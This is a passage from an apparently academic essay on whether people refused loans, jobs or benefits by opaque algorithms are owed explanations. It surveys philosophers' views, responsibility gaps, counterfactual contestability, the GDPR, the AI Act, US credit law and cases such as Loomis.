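The bank could reduce the problem by honouring its published rule. Whenever the rule says "approve" and the network says "refuse", it would approve the loan. Suppose this happens with 200 of every 10,000 applicants. If 30 percent of them default and cost the bank $10,000 each, while the other 140 earn it $1,500 each, the net cost is

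(60 × $10,000) − (140 × $1,500) = $390,000

or $39 per applicant. That seems tolerable, and the bank would then never refuse anyone who satisfied the rule. But Dunne might still have a question. If the network approves some applicants who fail the rule, he can ask why he wasn't one of them, and the rule doesn't answer that.

Taylor thinks the cost would be much larger, because a right to explanation would subject banks, hospitals and governments to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. However, Lui, Lamb and Durodola report in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* that the United States, Canada, the European Union, China and Poland already give credit applicants such a right in some circumstances. Lenders can evidently afford the explanations that these laws accept, though this doesn't prove that they could afford accurate ones.

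Vredenburgh also makes the duty depend on the stakes, so there is no right to an explanation when little is at stake. When a great deal is at stake and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, it must not use an opaque procedure that leaves people no chance to learn how to comply. If it distributes important benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided that the people competing for them are equally well informed, and an AI system could serve as the free expert.

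### Criteria that nobody can list in advance

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that requiring explanations leads to worse decisions in some fields. For an explanation to help someone advocate for herself, it must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria instead of fixing them beforehand. They find this conflict in human decisions and a structurally similar one in AI.

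This could happen at the studio. Its art directors could publish three criteria, such as anatomy, composition and range, score each portfolio out of ten on each one, and hire the six artists with the highest totals. Ms Pruitt could then have another expert check her scores, and she would know what to practise. But the best portfolio may be good in a way the criteria leave out, for example because its figures have deliberately wrong anatomy. If the directors have to defend every choice in terms an outsider can check, they will tend to hire the artists who score well, or else they will keep using their judgment and give reasons that didn't determine their choice.

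Cordasco and Véliz conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't support a general right to what they call thick explanation. Robbins's objection that explicability presupposes a list of acceptable considerations supports a similar conclusion, but Cordasco and Véliz's objection is harder to answer because, in the cases they discuss, people don't yet know what belongs on the list.

The argument is persuasive for portfolios, but the studio learns only how the artists it hired performed. It therefore has little evidence about whether its unexplained judgments are more accurate than the score sheet would have been.

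The argument is much weaker for loans, because the bank knows that it is looking for repayment. The argument could be stretched to cover the bank's need to discover which facts predict repayment. But the bank can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model, and for tables of meaningful facts the loss is often small, as it was on the COMPAS data.

Cordasco and Véliz accept that institutions sometimes owe a thick explanation for other reasons of legality, fairness and trust. If Ms Pruitt has evidence that the studio marks down women's portfolios, she can demand an explanation because of the suspected unfairness, whether or not the explanation would help her plan.

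### Explanations owed to the public

The arguments so far concern what an institution owes the affected person, but other philosophers start from what those in power owe the public. Reuben Binns and Jocelyn Maclure appeal to public reason, John Rawls's idea that people who exercise political power must justify it with reasons that citizens of differing moral and religious views can accept. According to Pamuk, Binns requires institutions to justify algorithmic systems by values that nobody could reasonably reject. Maclure proposes a strict requirement that institutions use only sufficiently explainable systems when the stakes are high.

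In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) argues that the appeal to public reason fails on both of the readings he considers. The first, that people must know how a system reaches its outputs, faces the familiar objections that nobody can say exactly how much understanding is enough, that opaque systems are often more accurate, and that doctors are opaque too. The second is that citizens are owed only reasons for permitting the system, which a public agency can give after rigorous testing even if the system remains opaque. Da Silva would allow at least lower-risk medical systems on this basis.

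The second reading seems sufficient for a diagnostic tool that patients want to work well. It is less satisfactory for Dunne, because an agency's reasons for permitting the network are not reasons for refusing him. Lazar helps to explain the difference. He thinks people tolerate opacity in medicine because trials can verify the results, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing, which is often not true of banks and applicants.

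Pamuk objects to Binns for another reason, arguing that if officials need only appeal to values that no reasonable person could reject, citizens receive justifications but have no part in contesting them.

Lazar's own argument starts from the view that power usually needs proper procedure and authority as well as good results. He adds a publicity requirement, under which the people who authorise power must be able to tell whether its holders meet these standards. He gives the example of a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret computerised lottery and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. Neither you nor anyone else can tell that she is a constable, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her authority over you.

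To meet the publicity requirement, an institution has to be able to explain the following:

- the rules it applies and the evidence it uses,
- whether it treats like cases alike,
- whether a trivial change in the facts would reverse a decision, and
- who authorised whom to decide.

A reasonably competent citizen must be able to use the explanation. Because the institution owes the explanation mainly to the political community, it does not have to explain every decision, but it must be able to do so on request. It may also explain how the system works as a whole. If publishing the details would let people cheat, it can explain them in private to the public's representatives.

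So Lazar's requirement could be met without Dunne learning anything. Lazar's argument complements Vredenburgh's but can't replace it. People can establish most of the items on the list from records and by rerunning the network, without understanding its internal features.

Lazar thinks that relying on systems nobody understands makes a community less self-determining. He compares it to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. The comparison is unfair when the model is well tested, since the horoscope reader has no good reason to expect success. But a community that follows such a model still doesn't know why its decisions are right, and this is Lazar's main point.

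An American policy from 2025 shows why an explanation for the public may have to differ from one for the individual. The State Department began using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. According to Pamuk, the department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and the students saw no evidence. If the government had told each student which phrase had counted against her, others could have avoided it, but citizens would still not have known what the system was designed to detect, how often it was wrong or whom it affected most. Pamuk thinks officials should justify these matters to the public, by political standards that citizens can dispute.

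It is unclear how much of this applies to private companies. Lazar distinguishes power exercised in the public's name, such as a benefits office's, from power exercised on the public's behalf, such as a platform's when it enforces copyright law. An ordinary company exercises power only with the public's permission. It must be able to show that it has this authorisation, but the standards of proper procedure may not apply to it. His argument is therefore much stronger against a benefits office than against Dunne's bank.

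### Consideration as well as explanation

Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people due consideration, which is different from information. Some of these duties concern evidence, and decision-makers can fail in them by ignoring available evidence or by using morally inadmissible evidence. The bank ignores available evidence if its form has no space for the sister's guarantee, and it uses inadmissible evidence if it uses Dunne's pharmacy records. A bank with a readable decision tree could still fail in both ways. An explanation might reveal these failures, but it wouldn't correct them.

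Other duties are practical and concern how decision-makers act on the evidence, including which decision rules they use. A benefits office that stops a family's payments over a missing signature may have all its facts right and still give too little weight to how a month without money would harm the family.

On this view, opacity matters because an officer who can't tell how the network used Dunne's facts can't easily know whether it gave them due weight. Grant and colleagues conclude that failures of consideration count heavily against using opaque systems. This conclusion doesn't rule out such systems, and a bank could address part of the concern by changing the important facts one at a time and checking that the score responds sensibly.

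Ms Pruitt may care more about having her work considered than about getting an explanation. The studio left 1,740 portfolios unopened. One art director could look at each for three minutes in 87 hours, or about two weeks of work. She might well prefer three minutes of a director's attention, even without feedback, to a page of reasons about drawings nobody had seen. It isn't obvious that the studio owes her this, but 87 hours seems less excessive given that the applicants may each have spent weeks on their portfolios.

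### The loan and the portfolio

Applied to the two cases, the views have roughly these implications.

| View | Dunne's loan | Ms Pruitt's portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The rule, the reasons for it, advice on meeting it, and free expert help | At most a general account of what the studio looks for, unless there are signs of unfairness |
| Maclure | No opaque network unless the bank can explain its decisions | The same, if one job counts as high-stakes |
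| Lazar | Proof that the bank is authorised, and more if it acts for the state | Little or nothing |
| Karlan and Kugelberg | Usually no explanation, if other safeguards work better | Usually no explanation |
| Taylor | Checks on who gets loans | Checks on who gets hired |
| Cordasco and Véliz | An explanation, so far as the criteria are fixed in advance | No thick explanation, except on grounds such as fairness |
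| Grant and colleagues | Proper weight for the relevant facts, including the guarantee | Proper consideration of the work |

Dunne has a stronger case for a right to an explanation. Credit can determine whether he gets a home or an education, and the bank knows what it is trying to predict and could explain its rule with little effort. The objections give the bank good grounds for refusing to describe the network's inner workings, but not for withholding the rule and the reasons for it, or for telling him something about his own case that it could have discovered was false.

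Ms Pruitt's claim is weaker mainly because she can apply elsewhere. Vredenburgh considers a single employer's decision less serious than a credit decision, and she takes no position on how many hiring decisions require an explanation. But if 40 studios bought the same scoring network, Ms Pruitt would get the same score of 41 at all of them, and she could no more avoid it than Dunne can avoid his credit record. Her interest in an explanation would then be much stronger, but a reliable and checkable account of what makes drawings good would be just as hard to give.

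Explanation may be the wrong remedy here. Vredenburgh allows that when people have too few routes to something they need, opening more routes can be better than giving everyone detailed advice about the existing ones. If ten of the 40 studios had their art directors look at every portfolio, Ms Pruitt would have far less need to know why the network gave her a 41.

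## Accountability and the power to contest a decision

An explanation does Dunne little good if the bank can ignore his reply. He also needs someone at the bank who has to defend the refusal, and someone outside it who can judge that defence. Critics of opaque models doubt that anyone at the bank can defend the refusal when nobody knows why the network returned 23 percent.

### Answering to a forum

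Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a manager, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot impose penalties but still get people compensation. If no consequences are possible, though, the actor is only supplying information. By this definition, a bank that published every parameter of its neural network would be transparent but not accountable, because no particular forum would be examining its conduct.

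Suppose Dunne complains to a financial ombudsman. A manager describes how the bank handled his application. The ombudsman asks why the cutoff is 15 percent and why the form has no space for a guarantor, finds the answers weak, and gets the bank to reconsider. This exchange meets Bovens's definition of accountability, although nobody has explained the network's calculation, because an actor has to account for his conduct, and the bank's conduct was choosing the network, testing it, setting the cutoff and acting on the score.

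If the ombudsman asks why the bank treated this particular man as a 23 percent risk, the manager can say only that the network returned that number and has a good record. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in the manager's position can be fully responsible for the refusal.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name in 2004. He starts from the way people assign responsibility for ordinary products. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Operating instructions, whether written or understood, pass control from the maker to the user, and responsibility goes with it. Matthias thinks that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

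1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she controls it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. So neither of them controls what it does in that case.
4. So nobody can justly be held responsible for it.

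One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have foreseen this, because the elevator had adjusted its own parameters since leaving the factory. The opacity of neural networks makes the problem worse. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to face the gap.

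Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, puts more emphasis on knowledge. Aristotle held that people are responsible for an action only if it originates in them and they know what they are doing, which includes knowing the instrument they are using. Coeckelbergh argues that judges who rely on risk scores and bankers who rely on credit scores do not fully know what they are doing if they do not know how the system arrived at those scores.

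Coeckelbergh's second argument is that responsibility is always responsibility to someone, so a banker who can't answer when Dunne asks why fails him, whatever she knows about her tool. He thinks developers and users should probably have to explain no more than anyone else does, and that a system is transparent enough if it lets a person answer those affected by the decision, even without a complete account of the calculation.

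### Answering for the choice of model

The usual reply to Matthias is that whoever chose, tested and deployed the model is responsible for doing so. This reply disputes the step from his second premise to his third. A fireworks company cannot predict which rocket will go astray, but if it knows that one in 500 does, it is responsible for firing them over a crowd. Knowing the rate and the kind of harm gives it enough control to be at fault.

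Matthias's own examples support this reply. One is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells, whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He concludes that the programmer did the best he could and is not responsible for the false alarms. But somebody decided how many to accept. Suppose one setting gives false alarms to 40 of every 1,000 healthy patients and misses 5 of every 100 cancers, while another gives false alarms to 120 and misses one cancer. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm under the second setting can ask the clinic to defend its choice of setting, and the clinic can do so without knowing why the system classified her cells as cancerous. Matthias also concedes that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. He treats this as a separate point, but it is much of what the executive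 would want to establish.

The premise about continual learning also applies poorly to Dunne's bank. Its network changes only when the bank retrains it, so the bank can test each version before using it and keep a copy of the version that scored him.

Wood and Rebera call the decision to deploy an opaque system the first and most important point at which people must exercise judgement. They think the default, other things being equal, should be not to deploy it. To justify deployment, an institution needs to expect a clear benefit, such as better outcomes or less work for the same result. If the bank never compared its network with a simpler model, the manager can offer the ombudsman only a weak justification for using it, even before they discuss Dunne's case.

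This reply deals better with blame than with explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people have treated four separate problems as one. The last column below covers how far each problem remains once an institution accepts responsibility for deploying a model.

| Gap | What is missing | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for a harm | Harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen |
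| Moral accountability | A person who can give her reasons to those who ask, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis | She can say why she relies on the model, but not why it returned this output |
| Public accountability | A public agency that can explain its actions to a public forum | Choices made by a private supplier whom the forum cannot question |
| Active responsibility | People who see a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Most of the problem, since accepting blame afterwards does not make anyone careful beforehand |

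Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations produce such gaps even without machine learning. At Dunne's bank, a supplier built the network, an analyst chose the training data, a tester approved it, a committee set the cutoff, and an officer signed the letter. Each can say, perhaps truthfully, that their part was reasonable. Explaining the network would not fix this, but the bank could fix much of it by naming one person in advance to answer for the whole arrangement.

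In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes writers who doubt that the responsibility gap exists, those who accept it but see little reason for concern, and those who are concerned. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) belongs to the first group.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that closing the responsibility gap often requires a person who is directly responsible for each decision, and that the best way to enable her to take that responsibility is usually a system that gives reasons for its recommendations. This is plausible if she has time to weigh those reasons and authority to reject the recommendation. A bank officer who signs 300 refusals a day has too little time to weigh the reasons for each, so her role is mainly to take the blame for them.

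### Contesting a past decision

Accountability to an ombudsman doesn't help Dunne unless he has grounds for a complaint. Smart and colleagues held that a decision is justified only if it can be contested, but did not say what information contesting it requires. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as providing information that an affected person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes having it reviewed, corrected or rerun. The paper distinguishes contestability from two other purposes of explanation.

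| | Justification | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | Using the model on a whole population | One person's future decision | One person's past decision |
| Who has to do something | Developers and institutions must show that the model is reliable and fair | The affected person changes her circumstances | The affected person finds the error |
| Relationship | Experts give the public assurances | Cooperative | Adversarial |

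"Justification" here means justifying the use of the model, which is narrower than morally justifying a refusal. The other two, advice and contestation, rest on different assumptions. Someone who advises an applicant on what to do next time assumes that the decision was sound and that the applicant has to change. An applicant who contests a decision suspects that it was wrong, and the institution may prefer that she not find out.

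For recourse, Dunne therefore needs to know about things he can change, such as his debts. To contest the refusal, he may need to know whether it depended on his race or age, which he can't change and which should not have counted. A single counterfactual explanation will seldom give him both kinds of information.

Huang and Grote require the information to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but not to prove a mistake. This is a lower standard than the one for overturning the decision, and it seems right because an applicant can hardly prove an error inside a system that only the bank can examine.

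### Which errors a counterfactual explanation can reveal

A counterfactual explanation takes little computation to produce and is easy to understand. Whether it reveals an error depends on the kind of error and on which of the many true counterfactuals the person receives.

Counterfactual explanations work best for contesting discrimination. If an employer's model would have selected a woman for an interview had she been white, that fact alone may be enough for her to demand a review. Huang and Grote argue that she can rely on that fact even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got her the interview.

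Checking one feature at a time can miss a combination that changes the decision. Suppose a job applicant, a woman who is not white, is 5 points short of an interview, and the model adds 3 points for being white and 3 for being a man. Changing either fact leaves her 2 points short, but changing both gets her the interview. With k yes-or-no features that should not count, there are 2^k − 1 combinations to check, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote see this growth as a serious drawback, but a program can run 1,023 cases quickly and report only those that change the output. Deciding which features to check is harder, because an address or a hobby can stand in for race.

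A generally accurate model can also err by relying on a pattern that does not fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that rates Yaojun at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not if he were not vegan. The pattern makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and must avoid too much iron. The counterfactual reveals the pattern, so he can explain why it does not apply to him.

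He has to know a fair amount of medicine to use it. Thalassaemia can also cause anaemia and fatigue itself, which weakens his case, because the model may have reached a correct output through a pattern that does not fit him. His objection therefore justifies reviewing the output but not overturning it.

Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote's example is Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. She will spot the mistake if the bank tells her that a ratio below 40 percent would have been enough and she knows that hers is 31 percent, but not if it tells her that she needed $20,000 more in savings. The bank could simply show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

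The file needs to include the figures the bank calculated as well as those it collected. Suppose Aisha pays $1,240 a month towards her debts and earns $4,000, which gives a ratio of 31 percent. The bank's software wrongly divides by her take-home pay of $2,700 and gets 46 percent. The payments and both income figures are correct, so she will find the error only if she can see the ratio. If the error occurs in a later step, counterfactuals may not help, because the bank would compute them with the same faulty software. Somebody has to repeat the calculation independently, as with the miscalculated teacher scores in Washington.

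A poor target variable (the thing a model learns to predict) is a different kind of problem. For example, a model might use the cost of a patient's care to measure her need for it. Huang and Grote discuss this under justification because it affects everyone the model scores. A counterfactual does not mention the target, but it may still lead a patient to question it. If she learns that she would have qualified for extra help had she spent $2,000 more on treatment last year, she has reason to ask what the score measures. If it measures cost, she has grounds to demand a review of both her own case and the model. Information about the target variable can therefore contribute to contestability by Huang and Grote's own definition.

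### Letting people query the model

An institution that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose that affected people should choose which changes to test and query the model several times. They recommend supporting people with case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier disputes, because someone may know every relevant fact about himself without knowing which ones matter. They also suggest extending model cards, short documents about a model's performance, to list the features that matter most on average.

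Suppose Dunne can query the bank's network 20 times. His case worker suspects that it penalises his neighbourhood, so they change his address to a street across town with similar rents and change nothing else. The score falls from 23 to 14 percent, below the cutoff for refusal. This does not prove that the address stands in for race, but it gives Dunne grounds to ask the bank for an explanation. If the bank had given him only the counterfactual it preferred, that he would have been approved if he earned $12,000 more, he would have learned nothing he could use to contest the refusal.

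There has to be a limit on the number of queries, since enough of them could let somebody reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. The amount of detail in each answer also matters. If the new address had lowered the score only to 16 percent, an answer of "still refused" would have hidden a large effect. Returning the score would show the effect but also reveal more about the model. The bank must also run the queries on the version of the model that scored Dunne, and somebody independent should be able to confirm that it did.

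Huang and Grote acknowledge that case workers cost money and that well-off people may be better able to exploit what they learn, but they leave open how much cost is tolerable. They also assume that the decision is fully automated. If an officer makes the final decision, Dunne would also need to find out how the officer used the score, because the officer may have corrected for its faults or added others.

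### Reasons owed by public agencies

Benefits offices and immigration authorities exercise state power, and administrative law often requires them to give reasons for their decisions. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that information about an algorithm's design can't fully meet this requirement. They imagine an official who refuses a man benefits. When he asks why, she tells him only who appointed her, under which laws, and what she does to avoid bias. She has defended the system without justifying her decision, and an agency that describes only its network's training data and accuracy does much the same.

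The agency could reply that the network's accuracy is a good reason to rely on it, even if nobody knows what supports a particular prediction. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that agencies may rely on such indirect reasons mainly when they have no direct ones left. They think an algorithm does have direct reasons behind it, which the agency acts on without disclosing. This overestimates the network. If its output comes from something like the imaginary feature that combined Thursday paydays and new telephone numbers, the agency may have no direct reason to disclose, which leaves the person who lost his benefits no better off.

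Their account of the case law also weakens Babic and colleagues' comparison with appeal courts, which can uphold a decision on any sound legal argument. Courts that review public agencies usually examine the agency's own reasons. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the US Supreme Court insisted on "genuine justifications" for the Secretary of Commerce's decision to add a citizenship question to the census, and rejected the official reason because the evidence suggested that the department had contrived it. A benefits office that used a network to decide a claim and then looked for reasons to defend the decision would be open to the same objection.

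English law has no general duty to give reasons. But in Oakley v South Cambridgeshire (2017), one of the judges said the law was moving towards the position that public bodies should give reasons unless they have a proper justification for not doing so. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think an official would find it easier to meet her legal duties if a statute expressly required her to use an algorithm, because she could then explain how using it related to those duties. They accept that greater accuracy may often justify using an opaque algorithm.

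Sarid and Ben-Zvi also raise a long-term worry. The sociologist Max Weber called modern life disenchanted, meaning that people believe they could find out how the world around them works if they wanted to. If many agencies used opaque models, this would no longer be true of government. They present this as a danger rather than a forecast. Few people ever find out how their tax office works, but being able to find out still protects them, because journalists and lawyers can do it for them.

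Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests substitutes for explanation when nobody can explain each output. An institution could publish stable principles for the system, send short letters of reasons when a lot is at stake, and offer a second look with a proper response. The second look is the most valuable of these, provided the reviewer does not simply consult the same score.

A letter can also give a reason that the law doesn't recognise. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) describe a system they built to check letters about CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. A language model translates the programme's rules into logical formulas, and a separate program tests whether the stated reason is consistent with them. In 50 disputed decisions from a public register of appeals, the system found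 breaches of the rules in explanations that looked reasonable or complete to human readers. A letter that passes this check states a lawful ground for the decision, but the agency may have reached the decision on a different basis.

### The GDPR and the AI Act

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the institution must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

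Lenders and credit agencies could have tried to avoid these rules, the lender by arguing that it merely consulted a score and the agency by arguing that it merely calculated one. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out this defence in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had told an applicant her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights of the factors secret. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The judgment makes the agency answerable for the score but does not define what would be a good enough reason for it. An agency can still use an opaque model if one of the exceptions applies and it provides the safeguards.

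In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in February 2025, the court said more about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

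Here the company has to tell the person what caused the decision, in terms she can follow, but it does not have to show that the cause is a good reason for refusing her. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that only interpretable models can satisfy the European rules, because post-hoc explanations merely approximate what a complex model does. This objection is fair for LIME's simple formulas, but it does not apply to a counterfactual that the company has checked by rerunning the model itself. An opaque network can therefore probably meet the standard the court suggested. It is less clear that a few counterfactuals would describe the "principles" behind a result if the network combined the data in a way that nobody could summarise.

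Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, since it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. Someone who is significantly affected by such a decision and considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Ms Pruitt's studio could explain the system's role by telling her that the network ranked her portfolio too low for anyone to open it. It is unsettled whether the "main elements" include the reasons for her score of 41. The studio may be unable to give those reasons, but it could comply with any model if it only had to say that it rejected everyone outside the top 60.

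Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the main duties for listed high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but the postponed chapter contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right has little practical effect until then.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

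Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give specific reasons to applicants they refuse. Its implementing regulation requires lenders to state the principal reasons, and saying merely that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. A letter telling Dunne only that he scored 23 percent would therefore be unlawful, but "missed payment in the past year" and "debts too high relative to income" would be acceptable if they were true.

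Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain why a factor counts. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the lender must say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The European rulings likewise require the cause of a decision but not a rationale for it. The commentary conflicts with Hadfield's suggestion that a lender may give any legitimate reason consistent with the facts.

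A lender using an opaque network can easily produce letters of this form, but it is harder to establish whether they are accurate. In a scoring system that adds up points, the lender can see where an applicant lost the most. Under the commentary, the lender may compare the applicant with the average applicant or with those who only just qualified, and these comparisons can give different reasons. In a network, the principal cause may be a combination of facts that has no name. The lender might then list the two largest SHAP values, which could misdescribe how the network produced its output for this applicant.

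In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer lending, stated that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. The bureau has cut back its enforcement sharply since 2025, but the duty remains in force because it rests on the statute and the regulation, and applicants can sue. However, an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason can seldom find out that it is false, so private lawsuits are a weak substitute for inspections.

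### Loomis and the Houston teachers

In State v. Loomis (2016), the defendant argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because the method was secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that he could at least check the answers on which the score was based. The court let judges consider such scores, but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must warn them of the score's limitations.

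The judge's own normative reasons satisfied this rule, so a model of any complexity could meet it. The rule protects defendants less than it seems to. If the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score, the score was unnecessary. Otherwise, the score affected the sentence, and her independent reasons do not fully explain it. A defendant cannot find out which happened.

Teachers in Houston had more success a year later when they challenged their school district's use of value-added scores, which Washington had also used. The district could dismiss teachers because of their scores. A private company calculated the scores with secret software, and neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce them. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim go to trial, reasoning that people facing dismissal are entitled to enough detail to show that a mistake has occurred. The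 district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

The teachers needed a way to check the calculation, but the judge did not require anyone to justify the formula. Even a simple regression fails this test if it is secret. A deep network could pass if the district gave a teacher's expert the network's parameters and her pupils' data, so that he could rerun it and compare the results. He might still be unable to tell her what she should have done differently. Rerunning the calculation would not have helped Sarah Wysocki in Washington either. If someone had inflated her pupils' earlier test scores, an accurate recalculation would have produced the same low rating.
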